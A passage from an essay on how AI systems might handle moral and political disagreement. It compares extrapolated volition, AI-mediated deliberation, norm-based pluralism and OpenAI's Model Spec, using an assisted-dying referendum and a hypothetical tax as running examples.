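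Better knowledge also doesn't remove scarcity. A patient who wants to die because there is no hospice nearby might still want to die after learning every relevant fact. But nearly everyone would presumably want that patient to have good care, so a very capable AI could act on that shared wish even while people disagreed about the law on assisted dying.

The main objection is that people might diverge as they learned more, leaving little for the AI to do. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer, who wants to hunt well and become chief, with a computer scientist, who wants to know whether a large random pattern in Conway's Game of Life (a simple simulation on a grid) would eventually die out. The scientist's interest came from living a different life, not from correcting one of the hunter's mistakes. Knowledge can give people new wishes as well as better ways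 to satisfy old ones, and MacAskill and Moorhouse's doubts about moral convergence suggest that different people would acquire different wishes.

Even a single person might develop in different directions. Yudkowsky imagines Fred, a hunter-gatherer who spends years learning enough to design an AI. Fred would probably design different AIs depending on how those years went, and Yudkowsky asks whether today's Fred would recognise any of those later selves.

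His partial answer is to measure the "distance" between a person's present views and their extrapolated ones, and to trust distant wishes less. If our remote descendants would probably value cheesecake enormously for reasons we can't understand, that is a reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but not to fill everyone's life with them. This caution is sensible, but it means the AI can't remove much deep disagreement without relying on selves that people wouldn't recognise. Ruth would readily accept a version of herself who has read the evidence on hospices, but she has much less reason to accept one who has spent a thousand years on moral philosophy and changed her mind about killing.

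### Agreement through an AI mediator

The Habermas Machine works with people's existing opinions. Researchers at Google DeepMind built it and named it after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that collective decisions gain legitimacy from free and reasoned discussion. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues reported results from experiments with more than 5,700 people in the UK.

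*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes a system that used two language models to look for statements a group could broadly agree on. Participants discussed public policy questions in small groups, and each began by writing down an opinion. One model then drafted possible statements for the group, and the other predicted how strongly the participants would endorse each draft. The group criticised the draft with the highest predicted support. The system used these criticisms to write new drafts and again looked for the one most likely to win broad agreement.

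Slightly more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. This advantage was modest, since about 50% would have preferred the AI's if the two were equally good. The AI's statements also took account of dissenting views as well as the majority's. After the discussions, participants' positions had often moved closer together.

That could mean people had changed their beliefs or values, or had simply found wording they could all accept. The system supplies no facts. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that it looks only for common ground among people who are already informed. Ruth might learn something about palliative care from a nurse in her group, but if every member shares a misconception, the group's statement will probably contain it.

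Acceptable wording is part of the explanation. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) uses "common ground" to mean propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing them deeply. Ruth's group might settle on "The law must protect patients from pressure, and everyone should have good care at the end of life." Both sides can endorse that sentence and still vote in opposite ways. Choosing statements by predicted support will tend to favour sentences like this one.

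People's own positions moved, which suggests that the discussions did more than improve the wording. But a position on a policy combines beliefs and values, as support for the made-up tax did, and a change in either could move it. Researchers could tell which had changed by asking conditional questions like Murakami's before and after the discussion. After one short exchange, beliefs, including those about what the other side wants, seem more likely to have changed than values.

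Some critics think agreement is the wrong aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's (2025) argument that optimising for consensus may interfere with people's freedom to speak for themselves, and that Habermas didn't think deliberation should be steered towards consensus. Palomo Hernández (2025) adds that anyone who chooses what to optimise and how to combine opinions is already taking a view of what deliberation is for.

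*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* partly answers this criticism by suggesting that the system could also show a group where its members really differ, so that a vote or negotiation can concentrate on those points. Other tools already do something similar. According to *Habermolt* (2026), Pol.is has people vote on statements and then sorts the voters into clusters, which maps a disagreement instead of producing one text. Fish and colleagues (2025) developed a way to choose a set of statements that represents opinions in proportion to their popularity. If a fifth of Ruth's town opposed assisted dying on principle, a set of five statements should include one that those people recognise as their own. That would record the residual value conflict, which a single agreed statement could easily hide.

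An AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* addresses this limit by letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This would allow many more people to take part, but if Ruth's representative agrees to a statement while she is asleep, her own beliefs and values don't change. She would still have to hear the arguments herself to be persuaded by them.

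### Conventions instead of convergence

Idealising people's wishes and mediating between their opinions are both ways to find something people can agree on. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* that designers should stop relying on such agreement. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though the paper gives only their own opinions.

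Leibo and colleagues criticize what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that reasonable people with enough time and information would end up with the same ethics. They compare it to Euclid's assumption about parallel lines, which geometers can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. They think a theory of AI safety can likewise do without convergence. They also think the evidence is against convergence, since some disagreements persist despite education, information and time to think.

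Leibo and colleagues argue that societies hold together because they have ways of managing disagreement, such as courts, legislatures, traffic laws and habits of compromise. Members of rival parties can pass a budget together without sharing any deep goal, as long as they follow the rules of the chamber. Leibo and colleagues therefore think AI designers should ask how people can live together, and they recommend four principles. AI systems should know a lot about the context where they work. Communities should be able to adapt the systems they use, within limits set by the wider society. The systems should keep learning from people's approval and disapproval. Many overlapping authorities, from users to regulators, should share control over what counts as appropriate behaviour.

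With this approach, the answer Ruth gets would depend on which assistant she asked. One run by a Catholic hospice might explain the church's teaching and help her think about her vote within that teaching, while one run by a patients' rights group might begin with her freedom to choose. National law would limit both assistants, and the referendum would settle what doctors may do. The losing side would have to accept the result, though nobody would have to change their values.

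It is less clear what would happen to the factual part of her question. Leibo and colleagues reject a general distinction between fact and opinion because communities differ over what counts as good evidence. Yet they separate disagreements that better information might resolve from those that come from incompatible values, and say that only the second kind requires shifting from seeking agreement to managing conflict. Without this distinction, an assistant in a community that believed morphine never relieves pain would have no reason to correct that belief, and Ruth might vote based on it.

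A more serious objection is that conventions can protect injustice. Racial segregation was once a convention in this sense in much of the United States, where people knew what was expected and punished those who broke the rules. An AI system that learned appropriate behaviour from the approval and disapproval of a segregated town would have learned to segregate. The people with the most reason to object would have been the least able to make their disapproval count.

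In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that shared ideas of appropriateness can stabilise bad behaviour. Leibo and colleagues go further in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), arguing that norms need not be fair or efficient. On this theory, a pattern of punishment becomes a norm once it is conventional, however arbitrary its content.

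The 2025 paper answers partly that norms change. One person can't change how strangers treat each other, but a movement can, and change may then come quickly as each person adjusts to what others are starting to do. The paper also argues that a society that protects pluralism can defend certain procedures and condemn extreme acts such as war crimes, even if it regards those principles as human inventions. And where authorities overlap, one can overrule another, as the federal government did when it enforced school desegregation after the Supreme Court's ruling in *Brown v. Board of Education*.

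This explains how an unjust convention can end, but it doesn't tell a designer whether an AI system should help end it or preserve it. Overlapping authorities helped in *Brown* because one of them disagreed with the local rules, but they are little use if every authority shares the unjust norm. AI could also make such norms more durable, since a system that follows the local rules in millions of conversations gives people fewer chances to notice that others might be ready to break them.

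Leibo and colleagues could reply that the alternative is worse. They warn that trying to find and impose a single set of correct values may become coercive, and a designer in 1950 might well have encoded segregation as one of those values. This is a fair point about trusting designers, but their description is less fair to Yudkowsky's proposal, in which the AI is supposed to hold back wherever idealised people still disagree. The AI needs some convergence in order to act, but Yudkowsky doesn't assume that people will converge on everything.

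### OpenAI's rules for its models

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, has to work for users who disagree now. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, announced a version organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care for the people a model's actions affect.

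Faithfulness to intent is the foundation of OpenAI's new Model Spec, and it resembles extrapolated volition but has a limit. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model should understand what people actually want instead of following their words literally. According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model should consider how a user might respond to overlooked facts or more time to think, and it can warn someone who is about to send an angry email. But it must not act on its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as if the user had already decided. A model that privately works out what someone "really" wants, or what a future society should choose, risks paternalism or worse.

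Yudkowsky recommends the same restraint between friends. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, Yudkowsky writes, "that settles it". But he doesn't extend this rule to a very powerful AI. He sees little moral difference between shooting Fred and a genie warning him that his wish is deadly, then granting it anyway. OpenAI's rule is safer when the model's predictions are unreliable or its makers are biased, and Yudkowsky's approach to powerful AI is safer when a mistaken instruction could kill everyone.

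OpenAI's Model Spec handles remaining disagreements mostly by letting different people get different behavior from the model. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a chain of command in which OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both sets of limits. By default, the model approaches questions objectively. It will take a particular perspective if someone explicitly asks, but it shouldn't adopt one just because it thinks the user wants to hear it.

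These rules suggest that the model should answer Ruth's question by reporting what researchers know about pressure on patients and explaining the principles on each side, and should leave the vote to her. If she asks for the strongest case against the law, it should write one. If she doesn't, it shouldn't give only that case just because it remembers from an earlier conversation that she goes to church. Following the Spec therefore reduces factual disagreement where there is good evidence, but leaves Ruth's values to her and the outcome to voters.

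This is harder when one user's wishes affect somebody else, or when people disagree about what counts as harm. Suppose a patient in a country where assisted dying is legal asks for help arranging it. Supporters would say the harm to minimise is unnecessary suffering, while opponents would say it is the death. A rule to minimise harm can't settle this without assuming one side's view of harm, and respect for human agency favours the supporters. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email is an easy case because the sender will probably agree with the warning by the next morning.

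OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) included some limits that hardly anyone would object to, whatever else they disagree about. It ruled out any use of OpenAI's models to facilitate severe harms such as crimes against humanity, and Mowshowitz found these "red lines" unchanged in the new version.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world on how its models should behave and compared their views with the Spec. The respondents largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI changed some of its rules where they didn't. The remaining disagreements were mainly about what content the models should produce and how they should handle politics.

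The survey is weak evidence that people share the same values. Two people on opposite sides of the referendum may both want a chatbot to be even-handed because each fears that it would otherwise favour the other side. High average agreement can also hide strong objections from a small group. But the result gives some support to Leibo and colleagues, because it suggests that people can accept common rules for an AI system without agreeing on the questions they ask it. Politics was one of the subjects on which agreement broke down, possibly because even-handedness there requires someone to decide which positions deserve consideration.

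OpenAI wrote in the 2025 publication that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) connects the Spec to OpenAI's aim that more people should understand and help to shape AI. Constantin reports that the company is again asking the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck. Still, OpenAI decides which objections to act on, and users whose objections it rejects can't vote it out.

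### Two ways to get the remainder wrong

Each of these targets depends on someone's judgement of how much disagreement would remain if people had better information. A designer can overestimate or underestimate this, and the made-up tax illustrates the consequences of each mistake. Suppose again that its true effect is to reduce both poverty and growth by 6 points. Anyone who gives poverty a weight above 0.5 should then support it, and anyone who gives it a lower weight should oppose it.

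A designer who overestimates the residual value conflict will build a system that treats the whole dispute as a matter of opinion. When asked about the tax, the system says that people disagree about its effects and that both views deserve respect. Suppose a voter gives poverty a weight of 0.55 but believes, like Group B, that the tax would reduce poverty by only 4 points and growth by 8. Her support is 2.2 − 3.6 = −1.4, so she votes against it. With the true figures, it would have been 3.3 − 2.7 = 0.6. By staying neutral on a factual question, the system has let her vote against her own values. Offering evidence might have corrected her beliefs, since AI conversations that did so have changed many people's minds about facts.

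A designer who underestimates the value conflict makes the opposite mistake. If the designer shares Group A's values, the tax looks like a good idea, and the system may then tell everyone that the evidence supports it. But the evidence supports only the two estimates of 6 points, and Group B can accept both and still oppose the tax. The system has then presented Group A's values as facts, and a user who trusts it has no way of knowing this.

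The same thing can happen with Ruth's question. The claim "Studies show that assisted dying laws are safe" includes a judgement about how many pressured patients are too many, even though it sounds like a report of evidence. Someone who thinks even one death under pressure is intolerable could accept every number in the studies and still reject the conclusion.

If a system could only choose between a plain answer and neutrality, the best choice would depend on how bad each mistake is. Let *p* be the probability that a dispute is really about facts, *a* the cost of staying neutral when it is, and *b* the cost of giving a plain answer when the dispute is really about values. Neutrality then has an expected cost of *p* × *a*, and a plain answer has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *b*. The plain answer is better if

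*p* > *b* / (*a* + *b*)

If a designer thinks that presenting values as facts is four times as bad as being needlessly neutral, the system should give a plain answer only when the designer is more than 80% sure the question is factual. If the two mistakes are equally bad, anything over 50% is enough.

Usually the system can do better by separating the facts from the values. It can say that the tax would reduce poverty and growth by 6 points each, which makes it worthwhile to people who care more about poverty than growth. It can tell Ruth how often researchers have found signs of pressure, how uncertain those findings are, and which of her reasons for voting no would remain if there were no pressure. It can also say that a shortage of hospice places is a reason to pay for more of them, however she votes.

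Dividing questions in this way requires standards of evidence, and people disagree about those too. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) discusses how to score whether an AI system changes its answer for a good reason or just gives in to the user. The paper warns that if only machine-learning researchers and philosophers write the scoring rules, they will tend to count a change as principled when it follows their own ideas of good reasoning and as giving in when it follows, for example, an Indigenous community's. It recommends building several perspectives into the rules or adjusting the rules to the setting.

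That would help prevent the second mistake, but taken too far it leads back to the first. A community may know things about its own land or illnesses that researchers have missed, and a system should treat that knowledge as serious evidence. But if each community's standards determine what counts as true for its members, the system can't correct anyone's mistaken forecast, including those that lead people to vote against what they care about.

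Each mistake can also make the other more likely. Americans who had read that ChatGPT was biased against their party were less willing to accept what it told them about economics. If people catch a system presenting values as facts, it will probably become less able to correct real errors. Its developers may then respond to the complaints by making it neutral about everything, including questions that have an answer.
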